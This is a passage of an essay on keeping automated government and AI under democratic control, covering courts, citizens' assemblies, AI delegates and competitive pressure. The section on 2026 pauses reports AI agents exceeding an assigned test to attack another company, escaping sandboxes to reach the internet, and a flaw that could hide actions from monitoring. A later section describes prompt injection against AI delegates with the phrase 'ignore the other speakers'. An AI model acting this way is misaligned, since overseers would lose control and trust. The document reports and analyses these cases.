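Courts, ombudsmen and auditors can correct a government only while they are independent of it and have accurate information. Robodebt is a mild example of how this can fail. Australia's ombudsman published a report on the scheme in 2017, and the government used the report in its defence. Beach recounts that the royal commission later found officials had obtained the report by deception. The ombudsman was still independent, but it relied on the department for its facts.

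Governments can also take over the bodies that supervise them. After Hungary's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it enlarged the constitutional court and filled the new seats. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them at once. It also closed the office of the data protection commissioner in the middle of his term and replaced it with a new authority. In EU countries, data-protection authorities enforce people's rights against solely automated decisions. The EU's highest court ruled against both the forced retirements and the commissioner's removal, but it didn't decide his case until 2014, and he didn't get the job back.

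*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) counts 59 episodes since 1993 in which a democracy declined substantially, 36 of which ended in its breakdown. Once a decline had begun, only about one democracy in five avoided breakdown. Democracies whose courts strongly constrained the government were more likely to avoid it, which is presumably why leaders who want fewer limits often target the courts first. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) finds that about 73% of declines in the past thirty years were followed by a recovery. The two findings are compatible, since a country can lose its democracy and later regain it, but people living under an automated state might find recovery harder than earlier generations did.

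Capture is also rarely complete. Poland's governing party had taken control of the constitutional tribunal by the end of 2016, and most independent lawyers stopped trusting it. Yet in 2018, after a complaint from the human rights commissioner, the tribunal ruled against the job-centre software that clerks had hardly ever overruled, and the government scrapped the software the next year. The software had little political importance. A captured court may keep correcting ordinary mistakes and fail only when the government cares about the result, which makes its capture easy to overlook.

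### Harm with no victim to complain

These cases can be read as a success. Australia and the Netherlands stopped the practices, returned money and exposed the people responsible, all without much disorder. They did so through ordinary institutions set up long before automation was a concern. On this reading, the two cases are evidence against the claim that democracies can't control automated government.

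But both countries are rich democracies with a free press, independent judges and lawyers willing to sue a minister, and they still took about five years. Every victim was also identifiable and had a letter stating what they owed. The average Robodebt was about A$4,000, enough for some people to challenge it. A country with weaker courts, or a scheme that took A$20 from everyone, might have produced no court case.

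Gradual disempowerment would often give people even less to complain about. In the county benefits office, a claimant whose money now arrives sooner has suffered no injury that a court would recognise. Nobody writes to a member of parliament to say that the office no longer employs people who could question a cruel rule, and opposition parties gain nothing by campaigning on that loss while the payments arrive on time.

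The Medicare hearing is some evidence against this pessimism, since a parliament took up a breach in which nobody lost money or private data. But that breach had a date and a culprit, unlike a slow loss of influence. A legislature could partly make up for this by requiring every agency to publish each year how many decisions software had made, how many of those a person had changed, and how many employees could still do the work without the software. If the last number fell from 40 to 3, journalists and members of parliament could ask about that specific drop while some employees could still do the work.

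## Letting the public decide how far to delegate to AI

Courts and inquiries mostly act after software has harmed someone. People can also set limits in advance. Green, for example, proposes that elected bodies approve each system before an agency uses it. Voters who want only people to decide when to refuse someone benefits could elect legislators who will pass that rule, or vote on it in a referendum. They could also give the question to a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations.

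### Legislation, referendums and assemblies

A law binds agencies and companies, and legislators can hire experts to get the details right. But voters choose legislators in elections that cover every issue at once, as the Dutch election after the childcare benefits scandal did. Legislators can also repeal a law before it has any effect. Colorado passed a broad law on high-stakes AI decisions in 2024, then repealed and replaced it before its main duties began. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) takes this as a sign that policymakers are struggling to keep up.

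A referendum lets the public vote on a single question. In 2021, 64% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have had private companies issue electronic identity cards. In 2025, a state-run version passed with 50.4%. Voters seem to have cared about who would run the system as well as what it did. But a referendum needs a yes-or-no question, and campaigns cost money. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors, and won with about 59% of the vote.

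Members of a citizens' assembly have time to learn about a subject and don't have to win re-election. The main weakness of these assemblies is that governments can usually ignore them.

| Route | Speed | Representativeness | Knowledge | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and legislation | Often a year or more | All voters, but on every issue at once | Expert staff and hearings, plus heavy lobbying | Binding until legislators change the law |
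| Referendum | Months to years | All voters on one question, though many stay at home | Whatever people learn during the campaign | Binding in some countries |
| Citizens' assembly | A few months to a year | A small group chosen to resemble the population | Several days or weekends of briefings and discussion | Usually none |

Governments can combine citizens' assemblies with referendums. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017, voters agreed by 66% to 34% the next year, and parliament then passed the law. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 people proposed a new voting system in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum, but the proposal failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

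### Public concern and low trust

According to Rose, nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI, yet they have little trust in the federal government or in technology executives. One survey he cites found that Americans would rather trust independent experts with AI guardrails than government or industry. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States.

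People also doubt their own judgement. When the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, surveyed Californians in the summer of 2025, only 8% were very confident that they could tell real online content from fake. 57% were very concerned about the effect of deepfakes and other AI-generated content on elections.

A legislature can't tell from these answers what to do. People who want "regulation" may mean safety tests for new models, a ban on deepfakes or a human caseworker, and pollsters seldom ask what they would give up to get it. Frazier (2026) makes a similar point about how little polls can settle in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Low trust strengthens the case for an assembly, since its members are not politicians or company executives. But they still depend on whoever writes the question and picks the speakers, which is usually the government.

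### From selection to official reply

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which finished in November 2026, went through the usual stages.

Organisers of an assembly contact people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population. The European panel had about 150 members from all 27 EU countries, including four members from Bulgaria. Even a random sample of 150 can be about eight percentage points off on an evenly divided question. Differences between those who accept and those who decline may matter more, because organisers can match a group to the population on age and education but not easily on interest in politics.

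The members then receive evidence. In this case it included the results of debates on an online platform where anyone could post and AI translated the contributions, as Magyar Nemzet's *Amikor nem csak a politikusok döntenek* (2026) describes. It also drew on more than 500 local events. This widened the range of views, but people who post on an EU website choose to do so, which brings back some of the bias that random selection is meant to remove.

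Members deliberated in three sessions, according to Vesti.bg's *150 граждани от ЕС обсъдиха в Брюксел как да бъде укрепена демокрацията*. They met in Brussels in September to agree on the main problems, met online from 16 to 18 October to discuss solutions and start drafting, and returned to Brussels in November to finish the text. Interpreters worked in 24 languages.

The panel made 23 recommendations on subjects from media literacy to transparency in political decisions. AI was one topic among many, so the panel was a weak test of whether citizens can set limits on delegation to AI.

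The Brussels Times reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, replied by thanking the members for "thoughtful and valuable contributions", and that the Commission said the proposals would inform its work. The Commission has no duty to adopt any of the recommendations, although Magyar Nemzet had told its readers that decision-makers could no longer ignore them. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens’ panel calls for door-to-door crisis guidance, inclusivity reforms* reports that another panel had delivered 20 proposals on emergency planning earlier in 2026, which were also to feed into an existing strategy. A better reply would address each recommendation, explaining why any were refused and giving dates for those the Commission promises to carry out.

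Taiwan has tied its consultations more closely to legislation. Audrey Tang, its first digital minister, often cites the government's response to scam advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people. In 2024 the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers so that the group resembled the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and AI helped to summarise what they said. The participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and to compensate victims of scams that the platforms left online. Parliament passed a law along these lines within months. The question was narrow, the public was angry about scams and the ministry was ready to act, all of which was less true of the European panel.

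Tang also credits Taiwan's approach with raising trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, figures that Rose repeats. Taiwan changed its president and ruling party between those dates and handled the first year of Covid unusually well, so the consultations can't have caused the whole rise.

### How often governments do what assemblies recommend

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed nearly 300 assemblies and similar bodies in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), but had information on implementation for only 55 of them. In about three-quarters of these, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten, none. The overall rate of implementation is probably lower, since an agency that ignored its assembly has little reason to track what happened to the recommendations.

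Averages also give a new leaflet the same weight as a new tax. In *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from local participation schemes in Spain and found that authorities were less likely to carry out those that cost more or challenged existing policy. A rule requiring a county to keep caseworkers it could replace with software would do both.

A leader's promise to act on citizens' proposals doesn't guarantee that the government will adopt them. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's climate convention, a group of 150 randomly chosen citizens, "without filter". The group made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three. His government weakened many others, and in 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

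In South Korea, by contrast, the government accepted a result it had not wanted. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against two half-built nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori, but in 2017 he let 471 citizens deliberate on whether to finish them. About 60% were in favour, and construction resumed. The government had said beforehand that it would respect the outcome, and the question had only two possible answers, so everyone could see whether it kept its word. A public that wanted to limit delegation to AI would do well to ask an equally definite question, such as whether software may refuse a benefit claim.

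### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long argued for government by randomly selected citizens. In 2023 she, Andrew Sorota and Tang applied the idea to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), published on 23 September, she and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

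Their argument rests on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The stag stands for a shared slowdown, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each party, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and holding back while somebody else races is worth 0. If p is the chance that everyone else holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, so it beats racing only when p is above 75%.

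If each of six other parties is independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do (p) is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and racing is slightly better. If each were 97% likely, p would be about 83% and holding back would be better. Small improvements in trust can therefore change the outcome. Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access, but evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government.

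*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August essay by Landemore, describes how a worldwide process might work. It would begin with a consultation through the big chatbots, because no government is in regular contact with so many people. Within months, this could produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. Over several years, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

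One objection is that nobody has given such an assembly authority over anyone. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. Nearly 800 would come from countries with a tenth of the capacity between them. Supporters see this as the attraction, since those people will live with the results, but it also gives the US government an easy reason to dismiss the assembly's verdict.

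Landemore concedes that a chatbot consultation would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison helps more with the question of who takes part than with authority, because the people who wrote those constitutions generally had a state that could enforce them.

Enforcement is just as difficult. Landemore compares the document she wants to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court enforces it. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. But the United States would be hard to punish this way, because it is the country best placed to withhold chips. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, argues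 that the companies' voluntary promises will need enforceable standards behind them. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan attack on a similar appeal by AI company employees, casts doubt on whether anyone could inspect Chinese laboratories. Despite the article's partisanship, the problem it raises is real, and an assembly could not solve it by voting.

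A smaller American proposal has a clearer means of enforcement. Frazier (2026) proposes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that 100 randomly selected citizens serve for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and the federal government would buy only models trained on one of them. Companies could refuse, but they would lose the contracts. But the rule would not bind anyone in China, and a later US government could drop it.

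The choice of experts might decide the result before members met. In Frazier's plan, a government centre would play a central part in compiling the training material and would evaluate the candidate constitutions, giving it a great deal of influence over 100 beginners. A global assembly could draw on the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 researchers come from many disciplines and regions. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, notes that all 193 member states set up the panel. But AI companies would still hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models.

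*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible division of work. An assembly is suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, setting limits on emergency powers in advance, and judging afterwards whether institutions kept to them. It is badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. In deciding how fast to develop AI, citizens could say how much danger they would accept for earlier medical treatments, and evaluators could estimate how dangerous a model was. The assembly would then depend less on experts, but where experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, the decision may depend on whom the assembly believes.

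### Tools for larger deliberations

Assemblies are small partly because discussion is expensive. If AI could take over some of the organising, many more people could take part.

The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants each wrote an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the one with the most predicted support. The participants criticised this statement, and the system revised it. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

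That is a modest margin, and most of the human mediators were not professionals. The experiment also measured whether people liked a statement, which is easier to achieve than getting them to accept a decision that leaves somebody worse off. A current model would probably write better drafts than the older one tested, but better drafts would not settle whether a county should pay for caseworkers.

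Camden, a London borough, has tried AI-supported deliberation on the future of adult social care. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that runs the trial, reports that more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a relative needed care. Demos then selected 41 of them to discuss the subject in three online sessions. A wider group was to comment on their ideas before the 41 reached their conclusions.

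Some discussions had a trained facilitator. In others, participants ran the discussion themselves, and software prompted people who hadn't spoken. Some of these groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice, and 83–93% of participants said they had been able to share their views in these sessions. But quieter members still said little, and several people found 10 to 15 minutes too long without a facilitator. Demos leaves open whether groups can manage without one. Silence matters more in an assembly than in most meetings, because the organisers chose each member partly to represent similar people.

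### Comments without citizens, and very persuasive machines

AI can also fill a public consultation with fake comments. American agencies must invite public comments on most new regulations, and people were faking them before language models could write them. The Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student.

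Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments submitted. People he tested could not tell them from genuine ones. He then told the agency and withdrew the comments. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by a language model. Legislators were only slightly less likely to reply to the emails written by the model.

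An agency could check that each comment comes from a real person, but commenters would lose some privacy and people without identity documents would find it harder to take part. The check would stop comments from invented people, but not letters that a company offered to write for real ones. Officials should probably give less weight to the number of comments and more to any new facts or arguments in them. A randomly selected assembly is harder to flood, because its organisers know who the members are.

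Assembly members can still be persuaded by AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional canvassers did.

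The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

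A median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is somewhat reassuring for a law that takes a year to pass, but much less so if a referendum is held the following week or people talk to the same chatbot every day. The participants had also agreed to chat for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot.

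An assembly could apply these findings by restricting AI systems to short messages at human speed, checking their claims before members see them and letting each side present its case. Giving both sides the same AI would not be enough because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company supplying it could decide which positions it will argue.

### Delegates that speak for one person

A more ambitious proposal would give each citizen an AI delegate that learns what she wants and argues for it in discussions she has no time to join. A disabled claimant could then influence a dozen consultations without reading the draft regulations.

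*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of involving 746 people in dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each person joined a discussion with AI agents, sent a delegate to one after an interview, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Delegates came second, closing 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness.

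In almost 6,000 further discussions with simulated citizens, they measured how much influence each delegate had. If p is the share of the budget that a citizen wants for each priority and g is the group's final share, then

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|).

A citizen who wants four priorities to get 40, 30, 20 and 10%, but sees each get 25%, has a similarity of 80. Delegates achieved more if their citizen told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 did best and Mistral Large did worst. Citizens who could afford a better model, or knew how to instruct one, might have more say than others in a process meant to give everyone an equal voice.

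On Habermolt, a public website, AI delegates can join discussions automatically and write opinions without supervision, using information stored about their users. Low, Duys and colleagues found in *Habermolt* (2026) that these opinions were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their delegates, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked what their delegates had written.

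More delegates would not fix such a bias. With 100,000 randomly chosen citizens, sampling error on an evenly divided question would be about 0.3 points, far less than for an assembly of 150. But if the model pulled every delegate five points towards its own usual answer, the result would be five points off however many people took part. Delegates also create a new way to cheat. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines prompt injection, in which someone's contribution includes text that an AI system will treat as an instruction. A person who read "ignore the other speakers" in a contribution would disregard it, but a delegate might follow it.

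*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares AI agents with the panel that deliberated on the Shin-Kori reactors. It finds that a discussion among agents can look like deliberation, or start from realistic opinions, without the agents changing their minds because of what others say. The Korean government had more reason to accept the panel's answer than officials would have if they simulated citizens instead of consulting them, because 471 people had listened to the arguments and some of them had changed their minds.

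Whether an AI delegate extends a citizen's influence or replaces her depends largely on what would have happened without it. Suppose the county holds a hearing on automatic refusals on a Tuesday afternoon. A claimant who works that day answers her delegate's questions the evening before and corrects its draft. The delegate then speaks for her at the hearing, which gives her influence she would otherwise have lacked. If the county later cancels its hearings and instead consults delegates built from old conversations, it will still report thousands of participants, but nobody will have asked them about refusals.

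Citizens who always send an AI delegate may learn less about the question and about one another, even if the delegate represents them faithfully. People in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves. Officials also learn from who attends, because a person who gives up an afternoon for a hearing may well vote on the issue or join a protest. Sending a delegate takes almost no effort, so officials may discount its message.

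The county could reduce these problems by keeping the hearing open to anyone who wants to speak and counting a delegate's statement only after the citizen it represents has approved it. Approval would need to involve more than a click, or the citizen would be in the same position as the clerk who had twelve seconds for each file. The delegate could ask her one question about the issue that its draft did not answer and add her reply, in her own words, to the statement.

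## How long restraint can hold against competition

Suppose the county decides after its hearing that only a caseworker may refuse a claim. No rival office can take its claimants, so it can keep the rule as long as voters will pay for it. A private insurer with the same rule would have to compete with insurers that let software decide, and a country whose companies and army all followed such rules would have to compete with other countries.

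Kulveit and colleagues expect limits of this kind to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their argument has three premises.

1. Keeping people in decisions means giving up something of value, such as speed or lower costs.
2. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it.
3. Those who accept the limit lose ground to those who don't.

If all three premises hold and AI keeps improving, a limit gets harder to maintain every year. The third premise also implies that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think limits can succeed only with international coordination, although limits might still be useful steps towards something better.

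Human review doesn't always put an organisation at a competitive disadvantage today, because it sometimes improves decisions enough to pay for itself. But review adds less accuracy as software improves, so it will probably become a disadvantage in more places.

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and the law requires a person to spend five minutes on each. At $40 an hour, skipping the review would save about $333,000 a year. If inspectors catch offenders one year in ten, the fine would have to exceed $3.3 million before obeying is cheaper. If instant decisions also added $3 million a year in profit, the fine would have to exceed $33 million. Lawmakers would have to keep raising fines or hiring inspectors as the software got better.

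Companies might also follow the letter of the law but not its purpose. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi predicts that many people would agree to act as fronts for AI systems, and that reviewers who argued with a system or slowed it down would expect to lose their jobs. He is no more hopeful about norms, which he thinks can hold only if people can detect violations and have enough leverage to punish them.

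### When the state pays for restraint

A government could tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human work, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the possible remedies. This would make restraint cheaper, so employers would have less reason to evade the rules. But the subsidy, like an income paid out of AI taxes, would make people more dependent on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden.

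If an insurer kept 500 claims staff only because the state paid their wages, the staff would have little leverage over the insurer, which would manage without them, and their jobs would depend on the next government budget. Similarly, a government that restricted AI-made media to protect public debate would gain more control over what citizens could read about the government.

Alaska gives some idea of what this dependence is like. The state has no personal income tax, relies heavily on oil money and investments bought with it, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state supreme court later upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans made the dividend a central political issue and elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment, but legislators, who also had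 schools to fund, kept paying less than the old formula required.

The burden might shift less if people owned shares in AI companies directly. The state would still have to enforce their ownership, but taking the shares away would be much more drastic than reducing a payment.

### A market that starts at 90%

Suppose insurers that keep human review have 90% of a market, and rivals that let AI decide have 10%. Each year the rivals' sales grow faster by a fixed factor g. If g is 1.1, for example, the rivals grow by 10% in a year when the other firms don't grow at all. The reviewing firms start out nine times as large, so the two groups are equal after t years, when gᵗ = 9. Solving for t gives

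t = ln 9 / ln g.

| Yearly factor | Years until equal, starting from 90% | Years until reviewing firms fall from 90% to 10% | Years until equal, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23 | 46 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

A large initial lead helps less than one might expect. Firms that start with 99% of the market are 99 times as large as their rivals, but this only about doubles the time they have. Cutting the factor by which rivals outgrow them each year from 1.5 to 1.1 more than quadruples it. A tax that removed most of the advantage of unsupervised AI would therefore give more time than a rule that kept firms using it small at the beginning.

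The model's most important assumption is that review slows growth every year, but it might instead add a fixed cost. An insurer whose prices were 5% higher because it employed reviewers could lose some customers once and keep the rest indefinitely. It would keep falling behind only if its rivals kept improving in ways that review prevented, for instance by changing their policies every hour. That seems more likely in financial trading than in disability insurance.

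The calculation also leaves out enforcement. A law that bound every insurer in the market would bring the factor close to 1, except for the effect of foreign competitors and firms that cheated. Some customers may prefer to deal with a person, and if a fifth of all customers always did, the reviewing firms' market share would never fall below about 20%. Serious AI failures could drive customers back to those firms. An insurer whose software wrongly refused thousands of claims might also face lawsuits that cost more than it had saved on reviewers.

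But the model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that firms using human review never abandon it. Managers who see a rival growing by 50% a year are unlikely to wait five years to respond. They may drop human review themselves, and it would then disappear from the market while the original firms still led it.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

The companies building the most advanced AI models compete intensely, so their behaviour in 2026 is some evidence about the third premise. In February Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now continue development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

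In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace this work, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

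The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

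OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out, and they found several. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The pause had a clear purpose, but OpenAI alone decided when it had been achieved. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified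 the fixes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with other governments, especially China's. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

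On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research continued. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety and security. The company had been listed on the stock market for only eleven days.

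Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei also wants a law to limit how quickly AI models help build their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. He proposes that Congress require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. This rule would deal with the third premise within the United States, because no company would lose ground to an American rival by obeying. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

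Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. Relying on regulators again shifts the burden, since a regulator strong enough to restrain AI companies could misuse its power or come under their influence. Anthropic hopes to lead by example while staying near the front, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks this also encourages its competitors to go faster.

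The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises it as a set of internal controls and outside audits. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines will make a broken promise easier to spot, but the accord remains voluntary.

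International coordination has begun with talks. The White House announced in September that the United States and China would hold a dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the technology but are otherwise very similar. Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

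Ten days later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only his account of the agreement. It would cover much more than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a general who ordered an attack could satisfy Bessent's wording even if machines then chose every target. The promise may last partly because neither country gives up much by keeping it. Neither leader wants a machine to start a war, and the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week.

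Companies have sometimes paused when their rivals didn't, which a strict version of the third premise can't explain. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and most followed an alarming incident. A gradual loss of influence may never produce one. The pauses also restrained only the development of AI and didn't stop customers from delegating more to existing models. In thezvi's view, stopping that delegation would take far more coordination than pausing development. He is probably right about whole economies, but less so about courts and benefits offices, which have no competitors.

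### Resistance and adaptation

In the August 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress. This criticism also applies to the stopgap argument. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He accepts, for example, that firms may use profits from automation to win favourable laws, but thinks layoffs may also produce unions, protests and laws that slow automation.

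He points out that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the machine-breakers of 1830. Hollywood's writers did so in 2023, when a 148-day strike won them a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance may therefore be most effective early on, while employers still depend on the workers.

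The timing of a public backlash makes a large difference in the insurance model. If the rivals' yearly factor is 1.5 for three years and a backlash then cuts it to 1.1, the two groups have equal market shares after about 13 years, instead of 5.4 without a backlash. If the backlash comes after five years, they are equal after just under seven, because the rivals already have almost half the market when it starts.

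Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the more restrained countries would fall behind. Falling behind doesn't always force a country to change course. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, and Germany has remained prosperous and democratic. But a difference in growth rates that compounded for decades would be much harder to live with than this fairly stable difference in working hours.

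Early decisions can also last. Jedlička gives the example of an 1846 law that settled a dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks and had lasting technical and financial effects. Human review might become similarly entrenched if companies, courts and insurers built their procedures around it. But a railway gains by using the same track width as its neighbours, while a company may gain by being the only one to drop human review.

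He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very advanced AI changes politics enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. He doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. People who depend on AI companies for their income, or who have become attached to AI companions, may defend the technology, and a failed revolt could strengthen those already in power. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them. His paper makes a smooth decline look less likely, but he doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be.

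### What delay is worth

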